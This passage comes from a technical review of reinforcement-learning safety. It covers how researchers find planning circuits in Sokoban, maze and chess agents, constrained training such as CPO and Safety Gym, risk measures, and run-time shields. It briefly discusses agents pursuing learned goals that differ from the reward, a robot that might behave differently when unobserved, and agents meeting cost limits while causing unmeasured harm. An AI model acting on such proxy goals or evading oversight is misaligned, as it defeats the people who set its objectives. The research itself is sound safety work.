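One of those uses is choosing between two routes that both work. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. After the researchers set the weights connecting the channels for those two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

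### How much behaviour this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the importance of the 59 channels that hold paths by erasing the information those channels carried over from the previous step. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore do most of the long-term planning, but the others also contribute.

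The account also predicted an odd failure. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. According to the account, this is because a short route's two ends meet sooner, not because the network compares lengths. To test this, the researchers started the network with two nearly finished routes in memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

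They see this as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network's learned preference differs from the reward, but the difference is harmless in ordinary levels. The experiment supports the claim about route length well, but a preference between two routes is much simpler than the goals people usually worry about.

The account also helped fix a failure on large boards. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer wall, and failed on a zigzag level larger than 15 by 15 because the activation faded as the route grew. Multiplying its memory-update weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, though larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The original output layer works only on boards of the training size, so these tests replaced it with a small probe that chose the same next action as the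 original layer 77.9 per cent of the time.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism was not an accident of one training run. However, Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, because they can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box halfway and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle by a single square can also switch the plan for no apparent reason. This is a particular concern for safety, because a test on one level may not predict what the agent does on an almost identical one.

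### Earlier work on CoinRun, mazes and chess

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already examined a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Bush and colleagues group that study with saliency-map methods. They chose probes for Sokoban partly because interpreting saliency maps can be subjective, as Atrey and colleagues had shown.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for an internal goal in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained to find cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The distance to the cheese helped predict where it would go. A simple statistical model was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese.

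About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels that were active at the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' values with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

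The researchers had only partial control over the agent. Subtracting the activation pattern associated with cheese made the agent seek it less, but adding the pattern had no effect. Moving the real cheese also steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels that tracked the cheese, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network, with 109 million weights, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines its network with a search, as KataGo does. They removed the search and tested whether the network considers future moves by itself. This version of the network had learned to imitate the results of an earlier model's searches, so it is only indirectly a product of reinforcement learning.

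Researchers studied a chess-playing network using activation patching, which replaces some of the network's activations with values from a slightly altered position. At one layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the probability of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching other squares generally had much less effect. A probe could identify the second move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

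Jenner and colleagues tested 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because the network solved them and a weaker network did not, and they don't claim that the network always looks ahead. They also tested only whether it follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), tests whether look-ahead fails in certain other puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Finding a sensible algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm determines the network's action.

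### Sparse autoencoders and other agents

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody proposes. Reading individual units is no solution in most networks, because they represent more quantities than they have units, so each unit responds to a mixture. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture without a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations h as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then uses that list to reconstruct h:

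z = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

a = the K largest entries of z, with the rest set to 0

ĥ = W₂a + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights and offsets to bring ĥ close to h. Each entry of a is called a feature. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies a robot policy using 2,048 features and a K of 64, so at most 64, or about 3 per cent, are active at once. It trains the autoencoder on 500 recorded runs to look for features associated with success and failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the same approach to policies that receive camera images and a written instruction.

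A person still has to work out what each feature means, and a feature that helps to reconstruct the activations may not affect the action. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the second problem by also training the features to predict the agent's action. It then checks them against named concepts, such as the shape the agent selected. The added training makes the features more relevant to behaviour, but only an intervention can show that the agent itself uses them. Chess networks are another common subject, in papers such as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

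*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two learned world models, networks that predict what an environment will do next, on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the game state almost as well as more complex probes did, and interventions confirmed that the models use this information in their predictions.

With several agents, a network may also need to represent what the others will do. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains probes for both a car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. This could help researchers tell whether a car crashed because it predicted another vehicle's path wrongly or because it predicted the path correctly but planned badly. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an overview of the subject, but multi-agent research lacks an account of any network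 as detailed as the one for Sokoban.

### Larger networks and less orderly worlds

The explanations become less complete as the networks grow. Researchers can follow a plan in the Sokoban agent from the first activation to the chosen move. In the chess network, they have found one important route for information and many components that seem to help, but not a full algorithm.

One obstacle is the labour of inspecting networks by hand. If an expert needs ten minutes per channel, the 96 channels of the Sokoban network take 16 hours. The chess network has 768 numbers per square after each of its 15 layers, or 11,520 in all, which would take 48 working weeks at the same speed. Most would probably be mixtures with no simple meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues partly automated the labelling for their four extra networks, but they already knew what to look for. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific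 Discovery?* (2026) has AI agents investigate planning in such networks, with a checklist that includes two-way search and revising bad plans. If AI agents can do this reliably, labour will be less of an obstacle, though somebody will still have to check their explanations.

Sokoban, the maze and chess also take place on grids. The networks keep information about each square at a matching position, so researchers know where to look. But the warehouse robot's camera moves with it, so the same shelf appears in a different part of the image at every step. Sokoban is also fully visible and has no chance events. On a wet floor, "the next push from this square" depends partly on whether the robot's wheels slip, so even a perfect probe could not always predict it.

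Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in another type of network and early signs in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations of this kind, including those for language models, come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

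### Why absence is hard to show

Safety engineers often want to know that something is absent, for example that a robot doesn't tend to speed up when nobody is watching. A probe that finds nothing can't establish this, because the network may store the information in another layer, spread it over many units, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A larger probe might find it, but is also more likely to calculate the answer itself. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that when people supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both.

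Interventions have a similar weakness. Suppose two units in the robot's network detect people, and either one can make the robot stop. Switching off one changes nothing, so an engineer might conclude that the unit plays no part. Switching off both would reveal the mechanism, but a layer of 50 units has 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ combinations of any size. The engineer also has to use an image in which the mechanism matters. If the robot speeds up only when the lights are off, every intervention on a brightly lit image could miss the mechanism that causes this.

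## Can training with safety constraints keep an agent safe?

A developer can try to prevent dangerous tendencies during training instead of searching for them in a finished network. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent crashes, but in the corridor the penalty needed rose from 9 to 81 when crashes became rarer. With constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead chooses an acceptable amount of harm, and the training program finds the penalty.

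### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A cost function gives a number for every step, as the reward function does. In the simplest case the number is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

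Some researchers discount the costs, but the corridor examples here simply add them up.

Suppose a crash costs 1 and the designer allows one crash in 50 runs, so the limit d is 0.02. The short route to the dock has an expected return of 7.695 and an expected cost of 0.05, which is over the limit. The long route has a return of 7.29 and a cost of 0. The best policy within the limit takes the short route with probability 0.4 and the long route otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and its expected return is about 7.45. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example, where the best policy within the limit chooses each of two actions half the time.

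This policy meets the limit only on average. On any run that takes the short route, the risk of a crash is still 5 per cent, two and a half times the permitted rate.

### Raising and lowering the penalty

The most common way to train under a limit is to combine return and cost in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost. The program trains the policy to increase L, and after each batch of experience it also adjusts the penalty:

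λ ← max(0, λ + α [J_C(π) − d])

The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The developer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the program adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

In the corridor, the short route is worth more as long as the penalty is below 8.1. (The earlier threshold of 9 was for a discounted penalty.) Suppose λ is 6, the step size α is 100, and the robot relearns its route completely after every change. At 6 it takes the short route, so the program raises the penalty:

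6 + 100 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 9

The robot now takes the long route and never crashes, so the program lowers the penalty:

9 + 100 × (0 − 0.02) = 7

At 7 the robot returns to the short route. If this continues, it uses the short route after two updates in every five, and its long-run crash rate is exactly 0.02. But no individual policy has that rate. Each one either breaks the limit or is more cautious than necessary, so a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a robot that breaks the limit.

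Real training changes the policy more gradually, but costs still swing above and below the limit. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a control engineering problem. The standard update only adds up past excesses, so it reacts late. His PID Lagrangian methods add two terms. One responds to the current excess, which damps the swings. The other responds to how fast the cost is rising, which can prevent it from overshooting the limit.

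An adjustable penalty is still much easier to use than a fixed one. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe region. The robot heavily violated this constraint with a fixed penalty of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

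A penalty that reacts late can be dangerous when the agent suddenly learns a new skill. In the same running task, an agent trained with an adjustable penalty roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its violations rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but it could also reduce the return substantially.

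Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy near the limit throughout training. CPO calculates the penalty afresh at each update instead of adjusting the old one. To do this, it needs to predict the cost of a policy that the agent has not yet tried. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra cost expected from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy π. Each update looks for the new policy π′ with the largest estimated gain in return that satisfies two conditions:

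J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≤ δ

The expectation averages over states from the old policy and actions from the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states. If the robot starts using another aisle, the costs it recorded in the old aisle may tell it little. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error:

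J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The proof assumes that each update solves the problem exactly and uses the true cost advantages. A developer usually can't calculate ε, because the agent may never have visited the state where this advantage is largest in magnitude.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the cost of a step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. If δ is 0.01 and ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed its limit by 140. To reduce this excess to 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and the agent would learn extremely slowly. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that guarantees the limit, but they chose the trust region because the stricter update's steps would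 be too small in practice.

The calculation introduces further errors. A network with thousands of weights is too large for an exact solution, so CPO replaces the return and cost with straight-line approximations and estimates their slopes from a sample of runs. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is acceptable. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports that these approximations often produce updates that break the constraint, and that correcting them can waste experience. It proposes a method that avoids CPO's computationally heavy matrix calculation.

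Achiam and colleagues left a margin for error by adding a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In their tests, CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task, while the adjustable penalty often overshot the limit or overcorrected.

### The Safety Gym results

Two years later, a harder set of tests reversed this result. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The three robots are Point, which can only turn and drive; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments with safety constraints. The layout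 changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

Ray and colleagues always set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, an older method that uses the same kind of trust region as CPO. They ran PPO and TRPO without a limit and also with a Lagrangian penalty. The table gives scores relative to ordinary PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit of 25, so 0 means that the agent met the limit and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as ordinary PPO did.

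| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Average cost during training, all 18 | Return, Doggo only | Excess cost, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

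For example, in an environment where PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode, CPO's overall score would correspond to about 84 and that of TRPO with a Lagrangian to about 27. The Lagrangian methods therefore came close to the limit, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to its approximation errors and the greater difficulty of the tasks. They also left out the learned estimate of danger that CPO had used in 2017, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because CPO had nearly met its limits without the estimate then. They tuned every algorithm by hand and trained each agent only three times per environment, so the exact ranking is less certain than the large gap in unsafe steps.

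The safer agents were much worse at their tasks. On average, the Lagrangian methods earned a quarter to a third of PPO's return, and with Doggo they earned almost nothing. A robot that barely moves can easily meet a limit on collisions, so meeting that limit is not evidence that it could walk through a cluttered room safely.

The limit is also lenient. A robot that meets it may still act unsafely in 2.5 per cent of its steps. The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so an agent exactly at the limit would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so it would take 2.5 million. Unsafe steps do no harm in a simulator, but nobody could train a real warehouse robot that way.

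Ray and colleagues therefore measure the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only final policies. Averaging over training is an improvement, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish steady costs from large swings. For instance, an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode gets the same score as one whose cost alternates between 0 and 50.

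Researchers have since built larger benchmarks on Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses 16 algorithms in 54 environments. It adds camera input, speed limits and tasks in which several agents share one reward but each has its own cost limits. *GUARD* (2023) aims to let researchers add new algorithms and tasks easily. All of these benchmarks are simulations, so they can't show whether an agent would keep to its limit on a real robot. Vignola and colleagues tested their method on robot hardware, but it relies on candidate models of the environment, which the methods in the table do not have.

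### What an average hides

Even an agent that exactly meets a limit on its average cost may do serious harm. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode. An agent with a cost of 1 in every episode meets it, but so does an agent with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one. In a warehouse, the first agent could scratch a hundred boxes over those episodes, while the second could badly injure one person.

A designer who cares about such cases can limit the cost of the worst episodes instead. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction of episodes with the highest costs, such as the worst 5 per cent. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches a certain level. The table shows both measures for three agents with the same mean cost.

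| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean | Mean of the worst 5 episodes | Share of episodes costing 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 in ten episodes, 0 in the rest | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 in one episode, 0 in the rest | 1 | 20 | 1% |

Of the last two agents, CVaR rates the one with the single disaster as worse, while the chance constraint rates it as better because its harm happens less often. The chance constraint would give the same result even if that episode had a cost of 10,000, so it suits harms that are equally bad once they pass some threshold. CVaR is better suited to harms that can keep getting worse.

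Estimating either takes far more data than estimating a mean. In Safety Gym, the Point and Car agents updated their policies after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, and the worst 5 per cent of 30 episodes is only one or two. If a robot crashes once in 1,000 episodes, about 97 per cent of such batches will contain no crash. A Lagrangian method will lower the penalty after each of those batches, even if the true crash rate is twice the limit, and raise it sharply when a crash occurs.

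Setting d to 0 requires an expected cost of 0, which means that the agent never does anything unsafe. But because costs are never negative, a Lagrangian penalty with this limit can rise and never fall. After enough accidents in early training, the robot may stop moving.

All of these measures also depend on training conditions, so distribution shift can make the true cost much higher than the calculated cost.

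Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, conclude that methods based on constrained MDPs are unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses because they guarantee only that the safety limit holds in expectation. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli go further, arguing that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee safety at any point and that trust-region methods such as CPO do not guarantee a safe update even late in training. Both papers propose rival methods, but these criticisms follow from the mathematics rather than from their own test results.

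### Learning about danger without meeting it

An agent does not know the cost of an action it has never tried, so a cost limit does not solve the problem of safe exploration.

Suppose the robot reaches the last square of the corridor for the first time and doesn't know what its actions do there. Turning leads to the dock, and going forward leads to a crash. Now imagine a second corridor that looks the same and has behaved the same so far, but with these two outcomes swapped. The robot can't tell which corridor it is in, so no learning algorithm can make a choice that is safe in both. The robot could stay away from the last square, but then it would never dock.

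A new algorithm alone can't remove this difficulty, because the agent needs some information that doesn't come from its own accidents, such as a model of the environment, records of earlier crashes, or a backup controller already known to be safe. Most agents in the Safety Gym tradition have none of these. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods without a model or stored experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. They consider agents with memory or a model more promising.

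Some researchers have proposed that an agent is safe if it can always return to where it was, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues object that this also rules out good actions that can't be undone. In the corridor, docking ends the run, so a robot under this rule could never dock.

Recent methods need substantial prior knowledge to guarantee safety. Goodall and Belardinelli's method learns how the environment behaves, but it starts with a backup controller and a set of states that the controller is known to keep the system within. They report no constraint violations in their simulated control tasks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their agent keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a set level throughout training, but they assume that the relevant transition probabilities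 are known. Both methods block or replace actions at run time.

*PROSH* restricts an agent's actions using learned estimates of the lowest future cost achievable after each one, without needing a model or a ready-made backup controller. The paper proves an upper bound on expected cost during training, which depends on how accurate the estimates are, and reports significantly fewer violations in its tests, even early in training. But the estimates are likely to be least accurate at the start, when the agent has seen few dangers and a robot learning in a real warehouse would need them most.

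### Which harms count

A constraint protects only against the harms that its cost function measures. In the easier version of Safety Gym's task of reaching a goal location, the room contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. An agent could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The benchmark's designers left the vase out of the cost deliberately, but the designer of a warehouse robot might forget to include a fragile object, or not know that it would be there.

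It also matters how the designer combines different harms. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues count a step as unsafe if the robot does anything on the list, so entering a danger zone counts the same as hitting a moving object. If a warehouse robot had a single limit for scraping shelves and bumping into people, it could stop scraping shelves and bump into people as often as the limit allowed. A constrained MDP can have a separate limit for each harm, and Safety Gym supplies a separate cost signal for each kind of hazard, but someone still has to choose the limits.

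Critics therefore argue that constraints only move the problem of misspecification from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function may be easier to get right, because it can carry over from one task to another. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble the next. They also suggest that agents could learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already learn rewards.

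These are reasonable conjectures, but Ray and colleagues did not test them. A learned cost function can also make mistakes. Suppose people label thousands of camera images as safe or dangerous, and a network learns to predict the labels. If the network fails to recognise a person crouching behind a trolley, it will record a cost of 0 when the robot hits them, and the training program will not raise the penalty in response.

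## Can a run-time filter block unsafe actions?

A safety filter checks each action a trained policy proposes and replaces those that are too dangerous. It can stop a robot that is about to hit somebody, whereas a cost limit in training only influences what the robot tends to do. Researchers call such a filter a shield if they compute it from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement.

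A run-time filter is attractive mainly because nobody has to understand the policy to use it. A good filter would keep a robot from driving into a shelf even if its network had learned the wrong goal. However, the filter has to predict what each action could lead to, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment.

### How to build a shield

A developer builds a shield in four steps:

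1. Model the parts of the environment that affect safety, such as how often the wheels slip. The model can leave out the reward.
2. Mark the unsafe states.
3. For each action in each state, calculate the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. At run time, allow only actions that keep this probability within a limit.

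The third step uses a value function for danger, β. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

Suppose the corridor is wet, and going forward moves the robot two squares instead of one in 5 per cent of cases. The lowest achievable crash probabilities are then:

| Distance to the crate | Go forward | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
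| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A slip at distance 3 is harmless because the robot can still turn on the last square. A slip at distance 2 causes a crash, but the robot can avoid the risk by turning in place forever.

A classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk, therefore blocks going forward at distances 2 and 1. The robot never crashes, but it reaches the dock only if it slips at distance 3. In the other 95 per cent of runs, it gets stuck at distance 2. A shield that allowed a risk of up to 5 per cent would let it continue.

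A program usually finds β by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applying the formula repeatedly. The estimates rise towards the true values, so stopping early makes the environment look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use a method that also calculates upper bounds, and build their shield from those.

### Small risks that add up

Now suppose the robot may crash in at most 2 per cent of runs. Its route crosses two wet patches, each with a 1.5 per cent risk of a crash and a dry detour around it. A filter that checks each crossing separately allows both, because 1.5 is below 2. But the joint risk is

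1 − 0.985² = 2.98 per cent

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall solve this by giving the robot a risk budget that it carries from state to state. The budgets of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, may not add up to more than the current budget. A crash uses a budget of 1, so if the robot crosses the first patch, its remaining budget q must satisfy

0.015 × 1 + 0.985 × q ≤ 0.02

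This gives a q of about 0.5 per cent, so the robot can't cross the second patch in every run. It can always take the detour, or it can choose at random between the two and cross in about a third of runs.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines the weakness of separate checks and a more general limitation of shields. Ideally, a shield would make every policy meet the safety limit and would never overrule a policy that already met it. With a limit of zero, the classical shield does both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper proves that there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

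For example, suppose a lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability, and each floor has a shortcut with a 4 per cent crash risk. A policy that uses only one shortcut has a total risk of 2 per cent, which meets the limit, while a policy that uses both has a risk of 4 per cent, which breaks it. When the robot proposes the shortcut on floor 1, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on floor 2. Allowing both shortcuts would let some policies break the limit, but blocking either one would interfere with a policy that uses only that shortcut and is safe.

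The risk budget avoids this problem by requiring the robot to divide its budget between the floors before the lift arrives, for example 4 per cent for floor 1 and nothing for floor 2. A filter added to an arbitrary policy doesn't have this information.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have acted safely on the other floor, so it allows both shortcuts and can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other floor and blocks both. A "saturated" shield meets the limit but could not allow any further policy without exceeding it. For example, it might reserve all the risk for floor 1.

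They approximate a saturated shield by adding choices from a log of the agent's behaviour. They add a choice only if even the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow stays within the limit. An online version starts as a classical shield and adds choices after each episode. It can't safely add them during an episode, because it would then allow the shortcut on whichever floor the lift reached, and the total risk would again be 4 per cent.

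The table gives some results for agents trained to ignore safety. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The separate check blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest action.

| Task | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield: risk, allowed | Separate check: risk, allowed | Online shield: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
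| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.0% |
| Small drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Large drone delivery | 5% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 0%, 16.0% | 5.0%, 24.7% |

The separate check blocked nothing in the first two tasks and was as strict as the classical shield in the third. The online shield kept to the limits, but it allowed only slightly more than the classical shield in power management, and no more for an agent that acted at random in the small drone task. It ran about 700 or more checks per second on a single processor core, which is fast enough for many robots. All these shields need a complete and correct model of the environment.

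### Braking distance as a barrier

A shield with an entry for every state suits a grid better than a vehicle, whose position and speed can take any value. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, a formula h that is zero or positive in states from which the system can stay safe.

Suppose a larger robot carries goods between buildings at 10 m/s. If it brakes at a m/s², its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a). A barrier function for an obstacle d metres ahead is therefore

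h = d − v²/(2a)

With a = 5, the robot needs 10 m to stop. At a distance of 15 m it has a margin of 5 m, so h = 5. The filter limits how fast the robot may use up this margin:

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

If u is the robot's acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ a(κh/v − 1), where the designer chooses κ. With κ = 1 per second, the robot can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when the obstacle is 30 m away. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake at its maximum of 5 m/s². The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, so it doesn't change the action when the policy is already braking hard enough.

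On a slippery floor where the robot can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m to stop. A filter built for the dry floor that waits until h is zero starts braking 10 m from the obstacle, and the robot hits it at about 7 m/s. The gradual filter starts to slow the robot at 20 m, but too gently, so the robot still hits the obstacle, though at a lower speed. Both filters use the correct formula but the wrong value of a.

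A designer could assume the slippery-floor value everywhere. The robot would then be safe on both floors, but with an obstacle 15 m ahead it could go no faster than 8.7 m/s, compared with 12.2 m/s under the dry-floor formula.

It is harder to write down h for a legged robot. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can calculate the states from which the robot can stay safe, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables such as position and speed need 10,000 points, while 36 variables need 10⁷². Researchers therefore often train a neural network to approximate the answer, but they then have to verify the network's approximation.

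### Learning what the floor does

Three recent methods try to filter actions without knowing exactly how the environment behaves. They differ mainly in what the developer has to supply.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Samples of every action in every state, and some knowledge of which transitions are possible | A limit on the probability of an unsafe run, with a chosen confidence | Three simulated environments, each in two variants |
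| Gaussian-process recovery | A backup controller and a region where it can keep the robot | A minimum probability of staying safe, once the learned model is accurate | Ten simulated control tasks |
| PROSH | Accurate estimates of future cost, which it learns | A limit on expected cost, plus an allowance for errors in the estimates | Six Safety-Gymnasium tasks |

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with a range. If the robot slipped in 5 of 100 trial moves, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip rate would be 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. If it slipped in 50 of 1,000 moves, the interval would be 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The shield uses the worst values in every range, so with a limit of 8 per cent, it would block going forward at distance 2 after 100 trials but allow it after 1,000. The real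 method needs wider ranges than these because all of them must contain the true probabilities at once.

The researchers prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit for all probabilities within the ranges. Under further conditions, the shield also loses little or no return compared with the best policy that is safe throughout those ranges. But samples alone can't prove that an event is impossible, so the developer has to know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability.

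The tests used an overall confidence of 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The shields that used ranges met the safety requirement, while a shield that used single best estimates often failed with small or moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement of safety used 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, so the proof is stronger evidence than any single measurement.

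The samples came from a simulator. A real robot that moved forward from the last square 1,000 times to collect them would crash each time, because it would not yet have a shield.

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by relying on their backup controller and its known safe region. Their Gaussian-process model predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. Before each action, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then handed control to the backup. The filter surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last lies inside the known safe region, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

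The guarantee adds up the permitted risk of each step. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that risk was 1 in 10,000 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe episode was 90 per cent. Across the ten tasks, the guarantee ranged from 90 to 99 per cent. It holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and its prediction errors roughly follow a bell curve.

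By the end of training, the method had no safety violations in any of the ten tasks, but it did have some early on, while the model was still inaccurate. Safety also reduced the return in some tasks. In a task that rewarded moving a cart at a target speed while balancing a pole, the method scored 30.7, while CPO scored 152 and was safe in 98 per cent of cases.

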